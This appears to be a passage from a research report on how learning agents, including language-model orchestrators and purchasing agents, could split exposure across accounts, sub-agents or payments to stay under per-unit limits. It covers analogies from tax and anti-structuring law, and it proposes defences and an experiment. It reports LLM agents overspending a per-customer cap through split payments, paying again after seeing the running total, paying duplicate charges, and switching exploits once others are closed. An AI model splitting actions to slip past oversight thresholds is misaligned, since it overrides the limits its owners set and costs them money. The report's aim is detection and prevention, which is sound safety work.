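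Still, the strategy is not easy to find. Under the invented schedule, an agent that earns 200 coins a year gains nothing by moving the first 40 coins, because it pays 20% on them in either year. Each coin it moves beyond those 40 saves a fifth of a coin. Houses are worth about 22 coins each, so the agent has to move roughly two before moving a third brings a gain.

Zheng and colleagues also had to keep their agents from learning to do nothing early in training. Many actions require labour and few bring in income, so they phased in the labour costs gradually. They phased in high tax rates too. A penalty on each extra account can end the search for a five-account split in much the same way.

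In the 2020 version, the planner's tax schedule scored 16% higher than the Saez schedule on the product of equality and productivity, even though agents avoided tax under both. The agents could choose when they earned, but not how many tax years there were. They also faced a tax rather than a cap, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to a limit that blocked any year above a certain income.

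### Agents that trade

Many finance papers apply reinforcement learning to optimal execution, the problem of buying or selling a large position at a good price. In the usual version, the agent decides at each moment how much of the remaining order to sell. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, leaves the details to an earlier survey by Hambly and colleagues (2023).

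The reason to divide an order can be put in one formula. Suppose selling *x* shares at once lowers the price the seller gets by κ*x* per share, and the price recovers before the next sale. Selling *X* shares in *n* equal parts then costs

$$n \cdot \kappa \left(\frac{X}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{\kappa X^2}{n}.$$

If selling 10,000 shares at once costs $1,000 this way, selling them in two parts costs $500 in total, in five parts $200, and in ten parts $100. If each order also costs $20 to place, the seller does best with seven orders.

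This is mathematically the same as a penalty on the square of the loss. It makes splitting easy to learn because an agent can improve one step at a time, as it can when each full account pays its own interest. Splitting into two parts saves $500, and each further part up to the seventh adds to the saving.

But a trader would split orders even if there were no threshold, so these agents show that reinforcement learning can produce order splitting, not that it would defeat a threshold. What they learn also depends on the simulator. Rawat notes that the successes of reinforcement learning in economics rely on accurate simulators. An agent that trains on recorded prices that never react to its orders has no reason to split them.

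### Tax schemes that evolve

Researchers have also searched for tax schemes automatically. *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms*, by Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, reports that the US loses more than $450 billion a year in unpaid tax. Much of this is hidden in shelters that combine partnerships, trusts and other legal structures in complex transactions. Someone who sets up such a shelter has a form of boundary control, because the tax due depends on which entity owns what.

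The search treats a scheme as a sequence of transactions. For each sequence, it calculates the resulting taxable income and an audit score based on features an auditor could observe. A genetic algorithm repeatedly keeps the better sequences, changes them and recombines them. Because it evaluates each sequence as a whole, it can keep a step that brings no gain by itself if the complete scheme brings one.

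Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, let audit policies evolve along with the tax schemes. They tested this on a known scheme called iBOB, in which a taxpayer uses a chain of partnerships to raise the recorded cost of an asset, so that selling it shows little taxable gain. The schemes and audit policies kept oscillating, as predator and prey populations do.

*Detecting tax evasion* describes the same pattern in real tax enforcement, where a new and possibly more profitable scheme replaces one that the authorities have closed. Similarly, when researchers closed two of three exploits, the trained models switched to the remaining one. An overseer who looks for one form of splitting, such as equal payments on the same day, may therefore change the form of splitting without stopping it.

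The evolved schemes differ from fragmentation in two ways. The audit score covers a whole sequence of transactions, whereas a per-unit threshold applies to each unit separately. The taxpayer also gains by changing an asset's recorded cost, not by keeping each entity under a limit.

### Language models with money to spend

The closest case with language models is Ma and colleagues' simulated company. Each of its five service agents could pay a customer up to $20 without approval. The company's handbook limited the total to $40 per customer per quarter and prohibited splitting payments to avoid a limit. But no software enforced the total, and an agent learned of these rules only if it searched the documents. Each agent could pay the customer once, so together they could pay $100.

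In 47 of 60 runs, the payments added up to more than $40, although each was within its $20 limit. Five of the ten models went over $40 in all six of their runs. The two best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, each did so in two of six.

The agents could raise a customer's satisfaction score by paying at least $10 to $15, depending on the complaint. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, and agents were supposed to close a case within six to ten. When Ma and colleagues increased the pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked earlier payments less often.

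In one run, agents kept paying after reading the running total, so ignorance of it doesn't explain every case. Three payments had already brought the total to $40 when the billing agent read that figure and paid another $10. The next agent read that the total was $50 and paid $15.

The customer was the only party in this simulation that might have split an exposure on purpose. Another language model played the customer, with instructions to seek compensation from different agents and not to mention earlier payments, so it didn't have to discover the strategy. The service agents hadn't been trained on the limit either, and they couldn't create further roles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a trained agent would discover how to defeat separate limits.

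In *FinVault*, the safety test in which an attacker asks for a split remittance, attack success rates in the compliance and money laundering scenarios ranged from 11.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52.1% against Qwen3-Max. These rates combine many kinds of violation, so they don't measure how often a model agrees to split a transfer.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures how agents spend money when nobody tells them to break a rule. It tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks, each with a budget. The most common failures were paying twice for the same data and paying more than the listed price. When a seller asked for a second payment, the models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

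That benchmark has no failure category for split purchases, and the agents had no reason to make them. The budget covers the whole task, so two payments of $5 use as much of it as one payment of $10. In the tasks about budgets, 94% of runs succeeded. That is encouraging for limits on the total, but we can't infer from it how the same models would treat a limit on each payment.

The Manifund crowdfunding page *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending human money* describes PayBench, a planned benchmark. In one listed scenario, an agent splits a $130 purchase into two of $65 to avoid a $100 approval threshold. The page showed no results as of November 28, 2026.

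The first phase of PayBench calls for 50 scenarios, with three models, three levels of control and five attempts each. Every scenario in which the agent should stop is paired with a nearly identical one in which it may go ahead, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. A splitting scenario, for example, might be paired with one in which the user really wants two separate $65 items.

If one of the 50 scenarios tests splitting, it would be run 45 times. Even if none of those runs produced a split, the true rate of splitting could still be about 6%, well above the rates at which training began to reinforce junk answers.

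### Firms, officials and taxpayers

People facing a threshold can read the rule or hear about it from others, so they don't need to discover by chance that splitting helps. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of money laundering, predicts that a launderer who knows the threshold will make as few payments as possible, each just below it, because every extra transaction takes effort and payments far below the threshold are no safer. The same trade-off leads the agent in the running example to fill each account to $10,000 before opening another.

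By the mid-1980s, criminals in the United States were splitting large transactions to avoid reports to the authorities, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime. The thresholds that banks use for their own alerts are supposed to be secret, and *Searching for Smurfs* describes this secrecy as the banks' main defence. But if a system visibly blocks payments above a threshold, a learning agent can find the threshold by trying different amounts.

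Firms can divide themselves, as well as their payments, to stay below a threshold. Onji (2009), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, studied Japan's value-added tax, introduced in 1989. Companies with annual sales below 500 million yen could use a simplified scheme, which gave larger companies a reason to register parts of their business separately. After the tax began, companies clustered just below the limit. This is consistent with some large companies having split up, but companies could also have stayed below the limit by holding back sales or underreporting them.

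This is a close match for control over unit boundaries, since one owner can register several companies that each qualify. It is a weaker match for splitting risk, because the limit was on sales and the gain was a tax advantage.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, examined public purchasing in the Czech Republic after a reform let officials choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain values. Contracts then clustered just below those limits. Officials can stay under a limit by splitting a large purchase or by lowering the estimated value of a single one, and only the first is fragmentation. Clustering below a threshold is therefore a reason to look for splitting, but it doesn't prove that splitting occurred. An overseer who saw many of an agent's accounts at $9,900 would likewise have to check whether they belonged to one plan.

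Even a published rule can take a long time to change behaviour. In *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*, Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013) studied a US tax credit for low-income workers that began in 1975. The credit first rises with income and later falls, so self-employed people can get the largest refund by reporting a particular income. Two decades after the credit began, reporting that income was common in some neighbourhoods and rare in others, although the same federal schedule applied everywhere. People who moved to a neighbourhood where it was common began to claim larger refunds, and those who moved the other way didn't go back to smaller ones.

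These taxpayers adjusted one reported number and didn't split anything, but their case shows that people can have an incentive without knowing how to act on it. Agents that share weights or a written record could spread that knowledge much faster than neighbours do.

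## Which training setups make splitting reachable, and what prevents it?

An agent can most easily learn to split its exposure when it can create units as an ordinary action and training credits it with what all the units earn. Among common training setups, an orchestrator that creates sub-agents comes closest to meeting these conditions. The most direct remedy is to limit total exposure and carry the running total over from one unit to the next, but this works only if the overseer can tell which units belong together.

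The table assumes each setup has a per-unit threshold, although most published training runs have none. Nobody has measured the rates in the last column, so its entries are judgements based on the experiments about exploration and prior knowledge.

| Setup | Who controls the boundaries | Where the rule measures risk | How far credit reaches | How likely the first split is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer training | The designer, unless an answer can run code | Each answer | The whole answer | Low |
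| Fixed-length episodes with a per-episode limit | The designer | Each episode | To the end of the episode | Low |
| Long tasks with tools | The agent, through its tools | Each payment or tool call | The whole task, thinly spread over many steps | Moderate |
| An orchestrator that creates sub-agents | The orchestrator, up to any cap on their number | Each sub-agent | The whole task, including the sub-agents' results | High |
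| Trading over several accounts | The designer opens the accounts and the agent decides how to fill them | Each account | All accounts, if the reward is total profit | High if each account pays by itself |
| Evolutionary or population training | Depends on the task | Each unit within a candidate's run | Everything in a candidate's score, even across episodes | Low for one candidate, higher across many |
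| A deployed agent with memory | The agent, if it can start sessions or open accounts | Each session or payment | Nowhere, without further training | Depends on what the model knows and what its notes contain |

An agent that gives a single answer or acts in a fixed-length episode has few ways to split its exposure, unless it can run a script. It may use up each allowance, as the Craftax agents did, but it can't create another.

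When the designer gives the agent several trading accounts, the units already exist. The agent only has to put exposure in each one, and it can learn to do so one account at a time if each account adds its own profit.

### What a language-model agent can create

For language-model agents, boundary control depends largely on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and runtime. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* explains that production systems have a fixed harness, so training that targets them has to leave it unchanged. A model can then learn to create sub-agents only if the harness offers that action. The survey compares 21 training methods and systems. Five let the number of agents change during a task, three partly do, and 13 keep it fixed. Most of them would therefore not let a model learn to create extra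 sub-agents, even if it had a reason to.

Where the number of sub-agents can change, it can become large. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents, and the company reports up to 300 for its successor, K2.6. If each sub-agent could risk $10,000, the highest possible total would rise from $1 million to $3 million under the same per-agent limit.

As of May 4, 2026, the survey found no method that trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Runs end when an outside signal arrives or after a fixed number of steps. The survey suggests training this decision by weighing the gain from one more step against its cost. This would not discourage the use of profitable sub-agents, and neither would a penalty on the number of sub-agents.

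An orchestrator that gets credit for the whole task may still learn slowly because, according to the survey, a completed run doesn't show what would have happened without the sub-agent. Early in training, a method can compare attempts that split the work with attempts that don't. Once every attempt splits, that comparison is no longer possible, so the orchestrator might keep splitting after the original reason for it has gone.

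Most academic experiments in the survey cover 10 to 100 steps, but Moonshot reports runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5 and 4,000 for K2.6. Small experiments may therefore overstate how well training assigns credit in large systems.

Models can already divide work when a prompt asks them to. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. The models created sub-agents, chose a model and tools for each, and ran several in parallel. The orchestrator had to delegate because it was not allowed to use tools or answer by itself, so the results don't show how often models would choose to split a task.

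Gao and colleagues also propose SwarmExp, a form of memory that summarises past runs as skills, tricks and descriptions of the available models, then adds these to the orchestrator's context. It improved performance on several tasks without changing the orchestrator's weights. A deployed purchasing agent with such a memory might record that four small payments went through where one large payment had failed. The agent could then repeat the split in every later session, even though no training had rewarded it.

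### A limit on the total

A limit on the total removes the first condition for fragmentation, and it helps if the agent can see how much of the allowance is left. An early version is by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*. Their agent starts with a safety budget *d*, and each action uses up some of it:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - l(s_t, a_t),$$

where *l* is the safety cost of an action and *z* is the remaining budget. (This is the form without discounting, which they used in their experiments.) The agent observes *z* along with everything else about its situation. As long as *z* is at least zero, it pays only the ordinary costs of its task. Once *z* falls below zero, every further step costs a large fixed amount.

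In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum, three standard learning methods with this addition stayed within the budget in every test, while methods that limited only the average cost sometimes exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few runs with the budget still went over. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from agents balancing a double pendulum, the agents left much of it unused and did worse.

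However, the budget resets every episode. With a budget of $10,000, an agent that places one $10,000 deposit per episode can still place $50,000 over five episodes. To prevent this, the designer has to carry the remaining budget over, so that the second episode starts with no budget if the first used the full $10,000.

If the remaining budget carried over during training, most rollouts would begin with an empty budget and teach the agent little. A designer could avoid this by training on random starting budgets and carrying the actual remainder over only after deployment. Sootla and colleagues developed training on random budgets for a different purpose. Their agents trained on starting budgets between 5 and 100, and then kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only on 60.

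*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to agents that learn from recorded data. It makes the remaining budget part of the state and lets the initial budget depend on the starting state. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies a similar safety state to the output of language models. If such a budget covered only one response at a time, a user or an agent could still spread harm over several responses. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that a limit the agent must satisfy with certainty can cause problems for dynamic programming (a standard way to calculate policies) and probably for deep reinforcement learning.

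### A penalty that splitting can't reduce

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do carry the total across episodes. Their agent never returns to a starting state, and the method divides its experience into episodes only for planning. A running total *z* records by how much the agent has exceeded its allowance so far. The agent's reward at each step is

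$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

where Φ is a penalty that rises with the total. Each step is thus charged for the increase in the penalty that it causes. When the steps are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

The agent therefore pays the same penalty for a given total, however it divides that total among steps, accounts or episodes. Penalties that grow faster than the exposure would otherwise reward splitting. Suppose the penalty is $100 times the square of the exposure, measured in units of $10,000, and opening accounts is free.

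| Full account | Penalty if the rule treats each account alone | Penalty on the increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $100 |
| Second | $100 | $300 |
| Third | $100 | $500 |
| Fourth | $100 | $700 |
| Fifth | $100 | $900 |
| All five | $500 | $2,500 |

A single account with $50,000 would also cost $2,500. Each full account earns $200, so under the first rule the agent gains $100 per account and fills all five. Under the second rule, it gains $100 from the first account but would lose $100 by filling another, so it stops at $10,000.

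Yu and colleagues use a penalty that is quadratic at first and then linear, so the penalty for any single step stays bounded. They prove that the total excess after *T* steps grows roughly no faster than the square root of *T*, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. The proof covers small problems with finitely many states, where the agent knows in advance how much of the allowance each action uses. Their simulations ran for 32,000 steps.

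Their limit also applies to the average over time. An agent that stays idle for half the time builds up a surplus and can then use twice its average allowance in the other half without penalty. A designer who wants no more than $10,000 at risk at any moment needs a limit on the current balance as well.

### What the total should count

The total has to include each deposit when the agent makes it, because a total that counts only past losses would register the risk too late. The five accounts lose nothing until a bank fails, so a budget for losses would still be full on the day before the agent lost $50,000. The total should also fall when the agent withdraws money, whereas the costs in Sauté RL can only accumulate.

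A limit on total ES can also fail if the overseer misjudges how correlated the losses are. If the limit is $12,000, an overseer who assumes the accounts fail independently would calculate a total ES of about $11,700 for the five accounts and approve them, even if they are all at one bank and the true ES is $30,000.

The overseer could avoid this error by adding up the separate ES figures. But the sum is $30,000 in both cases, so this rule would also reject five independent accounts that are within the limit. Without reliable information about correlation, the overseer has to choose between missing dangerous splits and blocking useful diversification.

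### Charges and fixed boundaries

Charging for each new unit can make splitting unprofitable, even though the agent still controls the boundaries between units. If each account earns its own interest, any charge above $200 per extra account is enough, by the unit-cost formula. If the bank pays $1,000 only to customers who fill all five accounts, the charge has to exceed $250, so a charge based on the average interest of $200 per account would be too low. At $225, for example, the four extra accounts would cost $900 and the agent would still gain $100.

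The charge also has to reduce the agent's reward. If the owner pays the charge but it isn't included in the reward, it has no effect on what the agent learns.

The main drawback of charging for each extra unit is that the charge applies whatever the unit's purpose. If an agent spreads $10,000 over five independent banks to reduce risk, it still has $10,000 at stake. At $225 per extra account, it would pay $900 for the four extra accounts to earn $200 in interest. The designer could waive the charge for approved purposes, but would then have to check whether the agent's stated purpose was true.

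Developers can also take away the agent's control over unit boundaries. In a language-model system, they can remove the action that creates sub-agents from the harness or cap how often the model may use it. Gao and colleagues' definition of an agent swarm includes a budget for the whole run, which may cover the number of agents, steps, time or money.

Fixing the number of units limits total ES, but removing sub-agents altogether also gives up the speed that developers want from them. A shared allowance keeps that speed because the orchestrator can still create any number of sub-agents. They all draw on the same $10,000, so thirty of them can risk $10,000 in total instead of $300,000.

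Any such restriction has to cover every route to a new unit. An agent that can't create sub-agents may still be able to open an account on a website.

Developers could also try to make splitting harder to learn in training. Short-sighted training such as MONA removes the incentive for a split that is rewarded only once it is complete, but not for one in which each unit is rewarded immediately. Reducing exploration would help little if a pretrained model already knows how to split.

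### Checking the whole record

An overseer who doesn't enforce a limit on the total during a task can still calculate the total afterwards. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases, each within the per-purchase limit, but they total $270 and no check enforces the daily limit.

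Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate checks on single steps can't detect splitting because no single step contains the total, but a check can detect it if it receives the total. If the payment system passed on the day's spending so far, a check on the third purchase would find $180 already spent and block the purchase. A running total can therefore catch the same splitting here as a review of the whole record, and it can also stop the purchase before it happens.

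The review is more useful when the amount changes after the check. In another example, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document lists $210,000, so the account doesn't need a review. A later document adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check. An agent could exploit a similar gap without opening a second account if a rule checked each account only when it opened.

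An agent might also change how its actions are recorded. Kurady and colleagues imagine a policy that requires escalation when an application has three or more problems. The first step finds four. Later steps correct an address, remove a duplicate and dismiss a small discrepancy. Each decision is defensible by itself, but together they leave one problem and no escalation. An agent that could relabel its own payments as refunds or internal transfers might lower its total in the same way. Kurady and colleagues propose recalculating every total from the original records and the full history, not from the workflow's summaries.

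Three of the four authors have email addresses at RunCtrl, which suggests a commercial interest in the kind of detector they propose. They support the design with invented examples and call for benchmarks to test it. They focus on accidental violations that arise from components working as intended, so they offer no evidence on how well the detector would work against an agent trained to raise its reward.

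They acknowledge that the detector can't recover records the workflow has deleted, and that it may miss information in an agent's memory or in outside tools that keep no log. Some policies need interpretation, for instance about whether a problem is serious. If similar language models run the workflow and review it, both may make the same mistake. Storing and rechecking full records also takes time and money.

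The most serious weakness in defenses against fragmentation is identifying who owns each account. A record of every payment doesn't help if the overseer attributes one agent's five accounts to five different owners. Kurady and colleagues note that aliases and multiple accounts prevent the detector from calculating the correct total.

### How cash-reporting law adds payments together

US law requires banks to add up related cash transactions and bans deliberately splitting them. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The federal rule *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately, across all its domestic branches.

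If a customer deposits $10,000 in cash at each of five branches on the same day, the bank has to report $50,000 once it knows the same customer made all the deposits. If the customer deposits $10,000 a day for five days, no day's total exceeds the $10,000 threshold, so this rule requires no report.

Spreading deposits out is illegal if the customer does it to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a prison term of up to five years, or up to ten if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The FFIEC, which coordinates US bank examiners, cites a definition that includes transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days.

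The daily total applies regardless of why the customer split the money, but it covers only a single day and only the transactions the bank knows about. The ban also applies to splitting across several days, but someone has to establish the customer's purpose.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes a case in which a customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money transmitter on the same day, to be sent to the same person. Neither agent knows about the other payment, so only the transmitter, which knows about both, can calculate the $14,000 total. Sub-agents with separate records are in the same position as the two agents, so a limit on their total has to apply at a level where someone can see all their payments.

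Purpose is harder to establish for a trained agent than for a person, because training may have reinforced extra deposits without the agent reasoning about the threshold. However, a developer can rerun the agent without the threshold, which is impossible with a bank customer.

Bans on splitting can also affect people who had no crime to hide. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used the anti-structuring law. The money came from legal sources in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which its origin could be determined, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*.

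The 91% figure shows that enforcement fell mostly on people outside the IRS programme's main target, criminal enterprises. Those customers didn't necessarily have innocent reasons for splitting their deposits, since the law applies to legal money too. TIGTA notes that the IRS adopted a policy in October 2014 of no longer seizing money from legal sources in such cases. An overseer who blocked every series of similar payments by an agent could likewise stop many ordinary purchases, such as two separate orders from the same supplier.

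### An experiment that would separate the conditions

We can test these conditions on the running example. The reward counts interest and the cost of accounts, but not losses. In the baseline, the agent can open extra accounts for $50 each, and training credits every decision with the reward from the whole episode. At first, the agent has a 5% chance of filling each account.

The experimenter would run the baseline with each of the earlier payoffs, $200 for every full account and $1,000 only for the full $50,000. Each row below changes one feature of the baseline.

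| Change | Prediction if each account pays | Prediction if only the full amount pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five accounts, learned early | Five accounts are best, but training rarely finds them |
| The agent has one account and can't open more | One account | One account at most |
| Each extra account costs $225 | One account | Five accounts are still best, but even harder to find |
| Training credits only the immediate reward | Five accounts | One account at most |
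| The starting policy proposes all five accounts in 1% of attempts | Five accounts, learned sooner | Five accounts |
| The accounts always fail together | No change | No change |
| A limit of $10,000 applies to the total | One account | One account at most |
| The rule sets no threshold | $50,000 in one account | $50,000 in one account |

The experimenter has to test both payoffs, because the $225 charge removes the incentive to split only under the first, and short-sighted training prevents splitting only under the second.

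The row with the 1% starting rate helps distinguish whether the agent has an incentive to split from whether it discovers splitting. With 256 attempts per training step, that rate would produce two or three complete splits per step, whereas independent choices at 5% would produce about one every 13,000 steps. If training still failed to reinforce splitting, a low starting rate could not be the only reason.

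The size of the gain may matter less than one would expect, because GRPO scales rewards by their standard deviation. If one attempt in a group gains $100 and the others earn nothing, it gets as much credit as it would for gaining $800. Under GRPO, a rare but complete plan should therefore spread at a similar speed whether extra accounts cost $50 or $225, as long as the other attempts earn nothing.

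Two results would contradict this explanation. If agents opened more accounts when the accounts failed together, correlation would have to affect learning other than through the reward. If agents learned the all-or-nothing split from immediate rewards alone, the experimenter should look for a second selection process, such as keeping only the highest-scoring runs.

Each version needs many independent training runs, because a single run may find the split by luck. If none of ten runs finds it, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If none of 30 does, the upper limit is about 10%. The experimenter should record the total exposure and the chance of opening a second account throughout training, since an agent may be close to learning the split before it first completes one.

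The same design would work for an orchestrator, with sub-agents in place of accounts and a spending limit on each. The experimenter would first measure how often the untrained model proposes a split, both when the prompt mentions the limit and when the model can discover it only through blocked payments. Comparing the two rates would show whether the model can find the threshold by itself or only responds to one it has read about.
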